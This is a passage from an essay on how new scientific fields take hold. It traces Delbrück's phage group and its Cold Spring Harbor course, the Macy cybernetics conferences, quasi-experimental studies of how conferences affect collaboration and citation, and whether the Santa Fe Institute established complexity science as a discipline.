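Griffith and Mullins also wanted to explain why some groups present their work as a revolution while others present it as ordinary progress. Exclusion by the leaders of their discipline does not explain well why Chomsky's followers called for a revolution. They attacked the older school of American linguists, but Bernard Bloch, who belonged to that school and edited its main journal, had helped to promote their early work. The two other groups had no better access to journals, yet they stressed their continuity with earlier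 research.

By his final chapter, Murray had simplified his original model. This was a sensible response to cases that fit poorly, but the simpler model needs to be tested on groups he did not use to produce it. He also organised his histories in the model's terms, and, as with Hollingsworth's judgements of leadership at Rockefeller, it is easier to recognise an organiser once the organising has worked. Because Murray included failures, his study is still better evidence than a collection of success stories, at least for the claim that good ideas need someone to recruit and place students.

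### Delbrück, Luria and Hershey

*The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) analysed a group that studied bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück was a German physicist who had moved into biology with the help of Warren Weaver's programme. He wanted to know how one phage could enter a bacterium and make about 200 copies of itself in half an hour, because he hoped the answer would reveal what genes are.

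At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York. Luria later recalled that probably nobody else was then studying phages to answer questions about molecular biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993). They agreed to spend part of the next summer experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where Delbrück was due to give a paper. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis whose papers they had noticed, visited Delbrück in January 1943 and became the third member of the group.

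In the same year, Luria and Delbrück published an experiment that gave others a model to copy. When phages attack a large culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive and pass on their resistance. Contact with the virus might make them resistant, or they might already have mutated by chance. Luria grew many small cultures separately and then exposed each one to phages. If contact caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same tiny chance of surviving, so the number of survivors would vary only modestly between cultures, with a variance about equal to the mean. But if mutations came first, a bacterium that mutated early would leave many resistant descendants, and a few cultures would contain far more survivors than the rest, which is what Luria found.

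Delbrück supplied the mathematics, which also gave biologists who learned it a way to measure how often bacteria mutate without seeing the mutations happen. If each culture has m mutations on average, and they happen independently, a share e⁻ᵐ of the cultures will have none. If a third of the cultures contain no survivors, m is about 1.1. With 200 million bacteria in each culture, the mutation rate is then roughly five or six per billion bacteria.

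Other researchers could not easily build on one another's results, however, because most of them used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the "phage treaty", under which members would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After that, a disagreement between results from Nashville and St Louis suggested an error or a discovery, rather than just a difference in the viruses used. Shared materials thus helped the group catch mistakes, which is the hardest measure of growth for young fields to meet.

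The agreement also had a drawback. The seven phages kill the bacteria they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for generations. Delbrück long doubted this, and André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute in Paris confirmed it around 1950, using a different bacterium. Lwoff had met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and found it stimulating, but he had not joined its course or adopted its viruses. Shared standards can help a small group make quick progress but also lead it to miss whatever falls outside them, so it was fortunate that Lwoff was not following them.

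### The summer course at Cold Spring Harbor

In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, and he was its main instructor for the first three years. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) gives its history. Delbrück wanted physicists and biochemists to attend as well as biologists, and he wanted them all to think quantitatively. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist, took the course in 1947.

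The course ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 students. Of the 130 or so who attended the first ten, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, or about three lasting recruits a year. If each stayed in the field for 25 years, a few weeks of teaching each summer would be enough to sustain a field of 75 people. But this estimate counts everyone who stayed as a result of the course. Some would have entered the field anyway, because people who give up part of a summer to learn about phages are already interested in them.

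Delbrück also started regular phage meetings. The first, in Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. From 1950 until at least 1981, the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor, and hundreds of researchers came.

Hardly any of these people worked for an organisation devoted to phages. The Long Island Biological Association, which ran the laboratory, describes Delbrück in its *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) as a professor at Vanderbilt University who had spent several summers at the laboratory. Others who worked on phages that summer came from the University of Illinois and from Iceland. Luria taught at Indiana University from 1943, and Hershey worked at Washington University in St Louis until 1950, when he joined a Carnegie Institution department at Cold Spring Harbor.

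This arrangement cost the field little because others paid for most of it. Universities paid the members' salaries and gave their students degrees. The laboratory depended heavily on wealthy Long Island families. Its director, Milislav Demerec, reported in 1945 that he had put off building summer cottages because timber and plumbing were scarce. Demerec had worked on the genetics of fruit flies, but he saw the promise of bacteria and phages and switched to them. The phage group was a network, but it needed a small independent laboratory with a sympathetic director as well as the universities.

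The group soon gained a more permanent base at the California Institute of Technology, where Delbrück became a professor in 1947. Researchers came to work with him there, including Elie Wollman from the Pasteur Institute. Many American members later spent time at the Pasteur, which a memoir of Delbrück from the National Academies Press calls the group's "European Vatican".

Researchers well beyond the group soon found its results useful. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of phage T2 with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulphur. Most of the DNA entered the bacteria and most of the protein stayed outside, which persuaded many biologists that genes are made of DNA, as Avery had argued eight years earlier. James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953, had been Luria's doctoral student. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a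 Nobel Prize in 1969.

The phage group closely fits Griffith and Mullins's model, with Delbrück as both intellectual leader and organiser. This is expected, since Mullins derived his stages from the group. The group also had advantages that many young fields lack. Its members disagreed about what genes were, but they already agreed on how to count bacteria, how to use statistics and what made an experiment convincing. Phage experiments take only a day or two, so the group could reject a mistaken idea within a week.

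### The Macy conferences on cybernetics

A series of conferences from the same period had more famous participants and much less effect on university departments. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity concerned mainly with medicine, held ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 on what became known as cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of its last action to adjust its next one, as a thermostat does. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the meetings, and the regular members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Claude Shannon came as a guest and demonstrated a mechanical mouse that could learn its way through a maze.

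Everyone attended the conferences by invitation, and most were already well established in another field. They talked for about two days and then returned to their own departments. They had no equivalent of the seven phages, so an engineer and an anthropologist could agree that feedback was important but had no experiment they could both perform. The conferences also didn't train beginners. Delbrück attended one and thought it vacuous.

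Cybernetics got few departments, at least in the United States. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the later Macy conference proceedings, founded a cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, but it closed in the 1970s. The University of Reading in Britain had a cybernetics department for longer, and the Soviet Union set up institutes for the field.

The conferences look more successful if judged by how outsiders used their ideas about feedback and information, which spread into psychology, ecology, family therapy and early AI research. The participants may not have wanted their own discipline, since part of the attraction was a language that existing disciplines could share. But people in those disciplines had little reason to correct or extend cybernetics as a whole, and nobody was training successors to the participants.

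Having a course and standard materials plausibly explains why the phage group lasted while cybernetics, which had neither, faded, but other differences could explain as much. Cybernetics covered a much wider range of subjects. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch in the early 1950s, and American military funders later put large sums into AI, which competed for the same people. Comparing two fields whose outcomes are already known cannot separate these causes.

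### What political scientists lost to a hurricane

Economists have found better ways to measure the effect of a single meeting. Doing so is difficult because researchers who go to conferences differ from those who stay at home, and organisers accept papers they expect to do well. In 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The cancellation removed much of this selection effect, and the programme was already public, so anyone could see who would have met.

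Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, compared this meeting with the association's three previous ones and with four years of a similar conference that the Midwest Political Science Association holds each April. They used a method known as difference-in-differences. If A stands for the share of the American association's participants who later wrote a paper with another participant, and M for the same share at the Midwest conference, the effect of the cancellation is

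(A in 2012 − A in earlier years) − (M in 2012 − M in earlier years).

Subtracting the change at the Midwest conference removes anything that affected all political scientists in 2012. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly, which seems reasonable because their other characteristics did.

The team followed 17,467 academics and excluded each person's co-authors on the papers they were due to present. On average, 15.6 per cent of participants later wrote with somebody else from the same conference. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. Nearly all of the drop was in collaborations between people at different institutions. The chance of writing with someone in the same broad subject area fell by about half, from roughly 5 per cent, but the team found no clear change for people in different areas.

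Missing the conference seems to have changed who the political scientists worked with more than how much they produced. Campos and colleagues found no significant fall in the total number of papers people published, and there were signs that people wrote with other colleagues instead. Papers from partnerships formed at meetings that did take place, however, appeared in somewhat better journals. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) could easily have misled readers about the size of the loss. It reported that the discipline had lost 76 papers to the hurricane, because the political scientists published 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624.

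Two members of the team, De Leon and McQuillin (2018), used the same hurricane to study citations in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*. They assembled 29,142 papers from the two conferences and searched for citations to about 15,100 of them. Within four years, 14.5 per cent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. They estimate that the meeting would have raised that share by five to six percentage points. They found no reliable effect on the chance of five or more citations after four years, so the meeting would mostly have helped papers that otherwise had no citations.

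Authors with little or moderate experience gained most clearly, apparently because discussion helped them improve or finish their papers. For well-known authors, the extra citations tended to come from people who would have been in the room. These comparisons between groups are less certain because they rest on smaller numbers. De Leon and McQuillin also counted a paper as uncited if they could not find it online. Authors often change a paper's title after a conference, so some of the papers they counted as uncited had probably been cited.

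### Random rooms at Harvard

A hurricane cancels a whole meeting, including the talks, dinners and job interviews. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues isolated one part of a meeting by experiment. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, four rooms each night, and put up a poster describing each person's idea. For 90 minutes, half the people in a room stood by their posters while the other half walked round, and then they changed places.

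Afterwards everybody received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people who had been in different rooms could still find one another. The main thing they had missed was talking face to face.

Sharing a room for an hour and a half made a pair 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together, raising the chance from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. Of about 6,700 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues would have expected 11 without any effect. The estimate therefore rests on about eight extra pairs and is only just statistically significant at conventional levels. Any effect is still striking, because these people worked for the same university and could look each other up online. The effect was strongest for pairs in the same clinical area.

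*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) looked beyond applications to research, following the participants' publications for six years. Electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom. Pairs who talked went on to write more papers together if their interests partly overlapped, but fewer if they came from the same field. Pairs from the same field also cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals. The estimated gain for partly overlapping pairs was 1.2 papers. Only about six in 10,000 pairs of Harvard medical faculty publish together in a given year, so an average gain that large is hard to accept, though the direction of the result is more believable.

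The six-year results are consistent with Hollingsworth's preference for moderate diversity. The early Harvard applications fit less well, because pairs in the same clinical area responded most. People may find it easiest to start a project with someone whose work is close to their own, but more rewarding over several years to work with someone whose work is a little less similar.

### Seeing a talk or only reading the paper

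Computer scientists can read most conference papers online, so their conferences are a hard test of whether attending adds anything. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, used records from a scheduling app in which people at 25 computer science conferences marked the papers they wanted to see. Sometimes two of a person's choices were presented at the same time, so they could attend only one. Since these clashes depend largely on the timetable, the researchers could compare how often people cited papers they had wanted to see, with and without a clash.

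Being free to see a talk raised the chance of citing it within two years by 1.5 percentage points. People also cited more of the unmarked papers in the same session, and these accidental discoveries made up about 30 per cent of the total effect. Both effects came from papers close to a person's earlier work. Teplitskiy and colleagues detected no effect for distant subjects.

Together with the hurricane and the Harvard experiment, this lets us compare how often the same outcome occurs with and without a meeting.

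| Outcome | Without the contact | With the contact | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A political scientist later writes with another participant | 13.2% | 15.6% | 18% |
| A political science paper has a citation within four years | 14.5% | about 20% | 39% |
| Two Harvard researchers apply for a grant together | 0.16% | 0.28% | 75% |
| A computer scientist cites a paper they had marked | 2.4% | 3.9% | 63% |
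| A computer scientist cites an unmarked paper in the same session | 0.4% | 0.9% | 125% |

The rarest events had the largest relative rises, which could mislead a funder who sees only those figures. For example, a meeting more than doubled the citing of unfamiliar work, but this meant one extra citation for every 200 opportunities. Small chances can still add up at a large conference, where each person might meet hundreds of others. But a young field with 30 members has only 435 possible pairs. At the rate in the Harvard experiment, putting all 30 in one room for an evening would produce about half an extra partnership on average.

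### Smaller and longer meetings

Most of the meetings that mattered to the phage group were longer and more intimate than these. The Gordon Research Conferences are closer in style. Each brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with a single series of talks and free afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 attendees of 15 Gordon conferences on biological subjects held between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two biologists who did not attend but had similar research interests, experience and publication records.

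Attending had no significant effect on how much people collaborated overall. But it raised collaboration with other participants by 9.4 per cent among people who had never written with another participant, and by 19.5 per cent among those who had. Chai and Freeman added one to each person's yearly count of joint papers before measuring the change, so for somebody starting from zero, a rise of 9.4 per cent means roughly a tenth of a joint paper a year. Junior researchers gained more new partners than senior ones.

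This is weaker evidence than the hurricane or the Harvard experiment. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for people's reasons for attending by predicting attendance from distance to the site, experience and similarity to the typical participant. The correction works only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance, but experience and similar interests surely affect it in other ways too.

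The Scialog meetings go further in arranging who talks to whom. About 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones spend three days together, and the organisers assign the younger scientists to discussion groups of eight to ten and smaller groups of three or four (*Catalyzing collaborations*, 2021). At the end, people form teams and write funding proposals. Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025), which runs the meetings, reported on a study of nine of them with 573 participants. Pairs were more likely to team up the longer they spent together and the smaller the group they met in. Virtual meetings were about half as effective as in-person ones at building a community. The proposals were due within days, so the study is good evidence about how teams form but provides little evidence about whether they last.

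Repeated contact seems to have more lasting effects. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies scientists who reviewed grant applications together on panels for the US National Institutes of Health. Using differences in when people served, it estimates that sitting together led them to cite each other more for up to ten years. The effect was larger for those who had met more often, which suggests that they gained some familiarity with each other's thinking, beyond learning that the other person existed. A group that returns to the same laboratory every summer for a decade has many more chances to build this familiarity than people who meet once at a conference.

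### From more collaboration to a new field

All these studies concern established subjects. Political scientists, biologists and computer scientists already have journals, jobs and broadly shared ideas of what a good paper looks like. A meeting helps them find a suitable collaborator or notice a useful result, and the studies measure this by counting papers, citations and grant applications. But members of a pre-paradigmatic field do not agree on what would make a result useful, and they could write many more papers together without getting any closer to agreement.

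Meetings tend to help people with closely related interests. That should encourage researchers in a new field whose few natural colleagues are scattered across many departments, as Delbrück's and Luria's were. Delbrück and Luria gained far more from finding each other than two political scientists with dozens of potential partners would have. However, a one-off workshop will probably convert few people from distant disciplines. Delbrück's course did turn physicists into biologists, but they spent weeks doing phage experiments and then had a community to return to.

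No study with a comparison group has tested how a course of that kind affects a young field. The closest study that Campos and colleagues mention is a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors. The workshop increased their publications and grant success, which suggests that a short programme can change a career, but these women had already chosen their profession. Summer schools for newer subjects, including those of the Santa Fe Institute, could provide a more direct test whenever they have more good applicants than places. The organisers could choose by lottery among applicants they rated equally and see who was still working on the subject ten years later. A lottery would remove the selection effect that makes Cold Spring Harbor's 30 recruits hard to interpret. A historian would still have to judge whether those who stayed had learned to settle their disagreements.

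## Did the Santa Fe Institute establish a science of complexity?

The Santa Fe Institute is the closest thing to a direct test of whether an independent institute can found a field. In 1984 its founders set out to create a new science outside the universities, and the institute is still running more than forty years later. Hollingsworth used it as a model for the two dozen institutes he proposed.

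The Santa Fe Institute studies complex systems, which are large collections of varied parts whose interactions produce patterns that are hard to predict from the parts alone. For example, an ant colony can find a short route to food although no single ant knows the way. Markets, immune systems, epidemics and cities are also complex systems. The founders hoped that such different systems would obey common principles.

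### How the institute began

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, began holding weekly discussions with senior colleagues in 1982. According to John German's *Conception to birth*, the Santa Fe Institute's own history of its early years, they wanted an institute without departments that would award doctorates and work on questions that fell between disciplines. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had trouble finding funding. The physicist David Pines, another founder, thought universities were "ill-equipped to nurture emerging new fields". *Santa Fe*, a portrait of the institute, calls the founders disenchanted with specialisation, but Pines denied that they were disillusioned.

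The founders' prestige helped them attract about 60 guests to two founding workshops in late 1984. Murray Gell-Mann, who became the institute's first chairman, had won a Nobel Prize for his work on subatomic particles. The founders had not yet agreed on a subject. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, while others preferred cognitive science or biology. In *My Part in an Origin Story* (2019), the physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls asking what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion, and then suggesting that they concentrate on a general theory of complex systems. This is his own account, and the invitation he received had already mentioned "highly complex, interactive systems". Still, the founders seem to have settled on complexity partly because it covered everyone's interests. The phage group, by contrast, had started with a question about how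 a virus copies itself.

Wolfram was right to worry about money. One early plan called for $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorships and $60 million to employ a hundred scientists. The institute's 1985 budget was $83,000. It eventually won grants from the US government and from companies, but in the early 1990s it gave up on awarding doctorates.

The institute became more like a network with a headquarters than like the Rockefeller Institute. In 1995 it had six full-time researchers in Santa Fe and 50 "external faculty" who worked elsewhere, according to the Scientific American article *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995). Many external members spend only a few weeks a year in Santa Fe. At the institute's "integrative workshops", two or three dozen people meet for a week or two, present some of their work, and then look for connections as a group. The institute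 has also run summer schools since 1988. It tried to set up formal research networks on subjects such as immunology and the structure of proteins, but none was fully established.

Universities and laboratories therefore paid most of the people the institute relied on, much as they had for the phage group. The US government provided about half of the institute's $5 million budget in 1995, and private donors gave the rest. Baker (2022), in *The ultimate think tank*, argues that the institute depended more and more on corporations and libertarian business leaders. *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, by the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni, goes further and argues that the institute's idea of complex adaptive systems promoted a capitalist view of the economy. Donors may well have liked this view, but that does not show they changed the institute's results.

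### The search for a general theory

Until the mid-1990s the institute's central aim was a general theory of "complex adaptive systems", meaning systems whose parts learn or evolve. One candidate was the "edge of chaos", which Christopher Langton and Norman Packard studied using cellular automata, grids of cells that each change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. They concluded that these grids store and process information best in a narrow zone between rigid order and chaos. Some people hoped this would explain how life evolves. But experiments by James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, also at the institute, did not support Langton and Packard's conclusion. The institute deserves credit because its own researchers tested the idea, though Mitchell complained that the idea's supporters responded to criticism by changing their definition of it.

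The physicist Per Bak offered another candidate, "self-organised criticality". If grains of sand fall slowly onto a pile, the pile steepens until one more grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size. In Bak's model, avalanches follow a power law, meaning that the number of avalanches of size s is proportional to s⁻ᵃ. If a is 2, avalanches ten times larger are a hundred times rarer, at any scale. Earthquakes and stock-market movements follow similar curves, so Bak thought one theory might explain them all. But researchers at the University of Chicago found that their real sandpile tended to alternate between stillness and large avalanches. Horgan also pointed out that intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies can both follow a bell curve, though nobody thinks they have the same cause.

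Horgan's article did the institute great harm, largely by quoting people connected with it. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found it, complained of "tremendous hype" and of colleagues who noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and at once treated it as a model. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life, the attempt to reproduce lifelike behaviour in computer programs, "basically a fact-free science". Later writers have sometimes wrongly presented this phrase as Horgan's verdict on the whole institute.

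One of Horgan's arguments was too strong. He cited a paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who said that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true, because knowledge of the system is always incomplete. The same is true of weather forecasts, which are useful because people can compare them with the weather. Jack Cowan and Maynard Smith made the better objection that some of the institute's researchers hardly compared their models with anything.

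In *Complexity sciences* (2021), Li Vigni says the institute officially abandoned its general theory after the article appeared. Some people had to leave, and the rest turned to narrower subjects such as contagion, ageing and the growth of cities. The article probably hastened this change more than it caused it, since Mitchell had already told Horgan that she did not know what a unified theory would mean.

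A later study suggests that giving up was reasonable. *Complex Systems Science* (Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues, 2012) collected about 215,000 papers on topics related to complex systems and linked those that cited the same sources, with stronger links between papers that shared a larger proportion of their references. It then ranked the sources by how much they connected different specialties. If the field had a general theory, it should have been high on the list. The top source was *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of computing methods, followed by Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory. A 1993 book on self-organisation by Stuart Kauffman, one of the institute's best-known biologists, came fifth. Papers that proposed universal mechanisms received many citations, but more than 90 per cent of those citations came from other modellers.

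The map has two weaknesses. About 40 per cent of the papers were included only because they contained both "control" and a word beginning with "complex", and many of these were ordinary biology. Grauwin and colleagues found that most of them ended up in a few groups at the edge of the map, so they probably did not distort the main result. The data also stop in 2008, and a theory might take longer to spread.

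Complexity researchers do not seem to have agreed on their field's classic papers either. When the institute published a collection of "foundational" papers, the network scientist Petter Holme objected that many of them had not led to today's complexity science. In *salon des refuses foundational papers of complexity* (2024), he listed five that he thought the collection should have included. Kuhn would expect researchers in a mature science to agree on which achievements their students should copy.

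### Many institutes and few degrees

Li Vigni has studied complexity science in more depth than anyone else whose work is relevant to this question. For his doctorate he did 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, including 115 complexity scientists. He also read the Santa Fe Institute's archives and visited about a dozen laboratories. He focused on the institutes in Santa Fe and Paris, so his findings may not hold in Asia or Latin America.

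Measured by the number of institutes, the field did very well. Using a list compiled by Wolfram, Li Vigni counted a couple of complexity institutes worldwide in 1980, more than ten by 1994, about twenty by 2001, forty by 2005 and sixty by 2010. The number then levelled off, and Li Vigni thinks it has probably begun to fall. Wolfram wrote in 2019 that there were hundreds, presumably using a looser definition.

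The count overstates the Santa Fe Institute's influence. Some of these places are older than the institute or adopted the label for convenience. Others, such as a Max Planck institute in Dresden, use the word "complex" as physicists had used it since the 1970s, and their staff sometimes know little about Santa Fe. Many have few permanent researchers. The label also attracted money. Between 2004 and 2015 the European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems research, and one of its officials told Li Vigni that some applicants only pretended to work on the subject.

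Universities did much less to adopt the field. Li Vigni names only three dedicated doctoral programmes, at the Open University in Britain, the University of Vermont and the University Institute of Lisbon. Only the Lisbon programme seemed to cover the main theories and methods from Santa Fe. Master's degrees were somewhat more common but usually taught just a few specialties. Some of the institute's members had started a journal, *Complexity*, but many researchers preferred to publish in established journals that counted for more in their own disciplines.

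The summer schools could not make up for this. More than a thousand students attended them between 1988 and 2010, over twice as many as took the phage course. But the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers Li Vigni met on his laboratory visits had come for a particular method or supervisor, and none mentioned the study of complexity itself as their reason. They also had good reasons not to call themselves complexity scientists. Those who spent time at a complexity institute could struggle to find a permanent job afterwards, because a physics department, for example, might doubt that their work on social behaviour contained enough physics. A German biophysicist recalled that colleagues refused to put "complexity" in the title of a project because people had "oversold" it.

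Li Vigni concludes that the institute failed to establish a discipline, meaning a field that can replace its members because it has an agreed body of knowledge, its own university teaching and recognised jobs. The evidence supports him. Complexity research has sixty institutes but still depends on departments in other fields for nearly all its recruits and most of their careers.

### Why complexity science became computer modelling

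Complexity scientists study cells, ant colonies and epidemics, but almost none of the institutes modelled on Santa Fe has a laboratory. Yet the Santa Fe founders' $230 million plan set aside $20 million for laboratories, offices and teaching rooms, and Gell-Mann said in 1984 that the institute would do experiments. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, Li Vigni (2025) uses the archives to explain why the plan for experiments failed.

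Most of the founders were physicists who already liked mathematical models and computers, and the institute never raised enough money for laboratories. In 1993 it applied to move into a large house in the hills outside Santa Fe. Some neighbours worried about traffic and what the institute might build. The city allowed the purchase but banned laboratories and student housing. The institute's vice-president, Bruce Abell, assured officials that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

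Lack of money probably mattered much more than the dispute. By 1993 the institute had already gone nine years without a laboratory, and its budget was a small fraction of what the founders had wanted. The physicist Daniel Stein, who worked there in its early years, told Li Vigni that experiments cost far more than the institute could raise, and that the new site then ended the debate.

The Santa Fe Institute was easy to copy because it had no laboratories. A similar institute needed little more than offices, computers and a list of visiting members. In 2013 the Santa Fe Institute replaced its computing cluster for $50,000. Such institutes could therefore multiply quickly on modest budgets, but their researchers had to rely on other people's experiments to test their models.

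After Horgan's article, the institute tried to correct this. Its next president, Ellen Goldberg, was a microbiologist, and its 1996 advertisement for postdoctoral researchers favoured people who planned to do experiments or collect data elsewhere. A few other places combine the two kinds of work. BioEmergences, a laboratory near Paris, films living embryos through microscopes and uses the images to build and test simulations.

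### Methods that other disciplines use

The best defence of the institute is that established disciplines have found some of its work useful. One example is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individuals who each follow their own rules. The economist Thomas Schelling had done something similar by hand around 1970, moving coins on a board to show how mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods. At the institute, Langton led the development of Swarm, free software that other researchers could use to build such models. Li Vigni lists about a dozen methods that complexity scientists share and says that Langton's version of agent-based modelling is the only one that did not exist before the institute. People used Swarm and StarLogo, a similar program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in theoretical biology, school science lessons and military planning.

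Agent-based models reached economics through funding from Citicorp. The bank had lost heavily in Latin America, and its chief executive, John Reed, wanted to know why its economists had not seen the trouble coming. In 1987 Citicorp paid for a two-week workshop at the institute for ten economists and ten other scientists, then gave $1 million over four years for an economics programme under W. Brian Arthur. Arthur and his colleagues built an artificial stock market whose traders kept several forecasting rules and relied on those that had recently worked. Prices stayed close to what standard theory predicts when the traders revised their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised them faster. In 2016 the Bank of England published an agent-based model of the British housing market, which it used to study limits on large mortgages. Doyne Farmer, who had been involved with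 the institute since its early years, was a co-author. Most academic economists still use other methods.

The institute also helped produce a well-known theory in ecology. Biologists had known since the 1930s that large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy, so energy use grows roughly as M^(3/4), where M is body mass. Nobody had a convincing explanation. Two ecologists at the University of New Mexico, James Brown and Brian Enquist, were looking for a physicist to help them, and someone at the institute put them in touch with Geoffrey West of Los Alamos.

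In 1997 the three proposed an explanation based on how blood vessels branch. They assumed that the smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every mammal and that evolution has minimised the work of pumping blood. A larger body needs more capillaries and longer vessels to reach them, so the volume of blood needed to supply n capillaries grows as n^(4/3). Blood makes up about the same share of body mass (M) in all mammals, so n^(4/3) is proportional to M. The number of capillaries, and the energy they can deliver, therefore grow as M^(3/4).

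Ecologists have since used this idea to study growth, lifespans and whole ecosystems, but others dispute it. Some measurements of mammals give an exponent closer to 2/3, and others suggest that no single exponent fits. Critics could check the theory against data, which was much harder to do with the edge of chaos idea.

A method for finding groups in networks has spread even more widely. Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published an early version in 2002, when both were affiliated with the institute. They later added a measure called modularity, which compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected by chance. In a network with two equally well-connected groups, about half the links would fall inside a group if links formed at random. If 90 per cent do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Biologists and sociologists use the measure, and Grauwin and colleagues used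 it to divide their map of complexity science into specialties.

Citation data also suggest that the institute influenced other fields. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) examined the institute's first 20 years and found that its researchers drew heavily on ecology and genetics and influenced subjects including artificial intelligence and machine learning. But citations to its researchers do not show that they needed the institute to do their work. John Holland, for example, had developed genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by imitating evolution, at the University of Michigan before the institute existed.

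### What would have happened without the institute

Cheap computers would have brought simulation to most of these disciplines anyway. The philosopher Franck Varenne thinks the spread of personal computers was a main reason complexity became a recognised subject in the 1980s. Li Vigni replies that computers were necessary but not sufficient, because people had long studied cities and markets in other ways and could have kept doing so. Both points are reasonable, since computers explain why ecologists and economists started running simulations, but not why some of them came to think they were all working on the same subject.

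Network science probably depended on the institute even less. Two of the field's most influential papers came from universities. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, at Cornell, showed how a few long-distance links can connect a large network closely. The next year Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, at Notre Dame, explained how a few members of a network can end up with most of the connections. Sociologists and psychologists had already studied networks for decades. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a history based on citations, dates the arrival of complexity scientists in social network research to about 1998 and gives Newman much of the credit for their influence. In *the holistic tribes* (2024), Holme leaves most network science out of the history of complex systems because it fits so well into mainstream science.

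The number of complexity institutes doubled between 2001 and 2005. Li Vigni thinks the success of network science was very likely the reason, and European funding for complex systems began during the same period. So many of the new institutes might have opened even if the Santa Fe Institute had never existed, though under another name.

Other people were also trying to start a science of complex systems. Wolfram helped organise the first conference on cellular automata at Los Alamos in 1983, and in 1986 he opened a research centre at the University of Illinois and founded a journal, *Complex Systems*. He soon tired of raising money and left to develop the software Mathematica. The physical chemist Ilya Prigogine's group in Brussels worked on related problems. Research on complex systems would have continued without the institute, although perhaps with less publicity and less contact between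 disciplines.

The institute's own contribution is clearest in the people it brought together. West, Brown and Enquist might never have met without it, and Citicorp probably would not have paid for economists and physicists to spend two weeks in discussion at an ordinary university. The institute also did more than anyone else to make "complexity" a name known to scientists and the public. Wolfram says that when he talks about his research, people still ask whether it is like what the Santa Fe Institute does.

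### A platform instead of a discipline

Few complexity scientists still share the founders' goal of making complexity a discipline. Of the 115 whom Li Vigni interviewed, only six did, and five of those six raised money and built institutions for complexity research. Most of the others described complexity as an approach, or as an umbrella for work between disciplines.

Li Vigni therefore proposes calling the field a "scientific platform". Researchers from different specialties meet there for a while and then leave in different directions, like travellers on a railway platform. They share methods, meeting places and a label that helps them raise money. Many hold a minority position in their own disciplines, and they return with new tools and allies. For example, public health specialists were at first reluctant to accept the physicists who moved into epidemiology in the 2000s, but some of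 the physicists won acceptance after their forecasts proved useful and they had worked with health officials. Geographers who use complexity methods have had a more mixed reception, because colleagues who prefer qualitative research call the methods reductionist.

The citation map offers some support for this picture. Grauwin and colleagues found that disciplines often connect through small specialties built around a shared tool or concept, which they call "trading zones". One of these, the analysis of gene activity data, accounted for only 2.3 per cent of the papers on neural networks but 46 per cent of the links between neural networks and biology.

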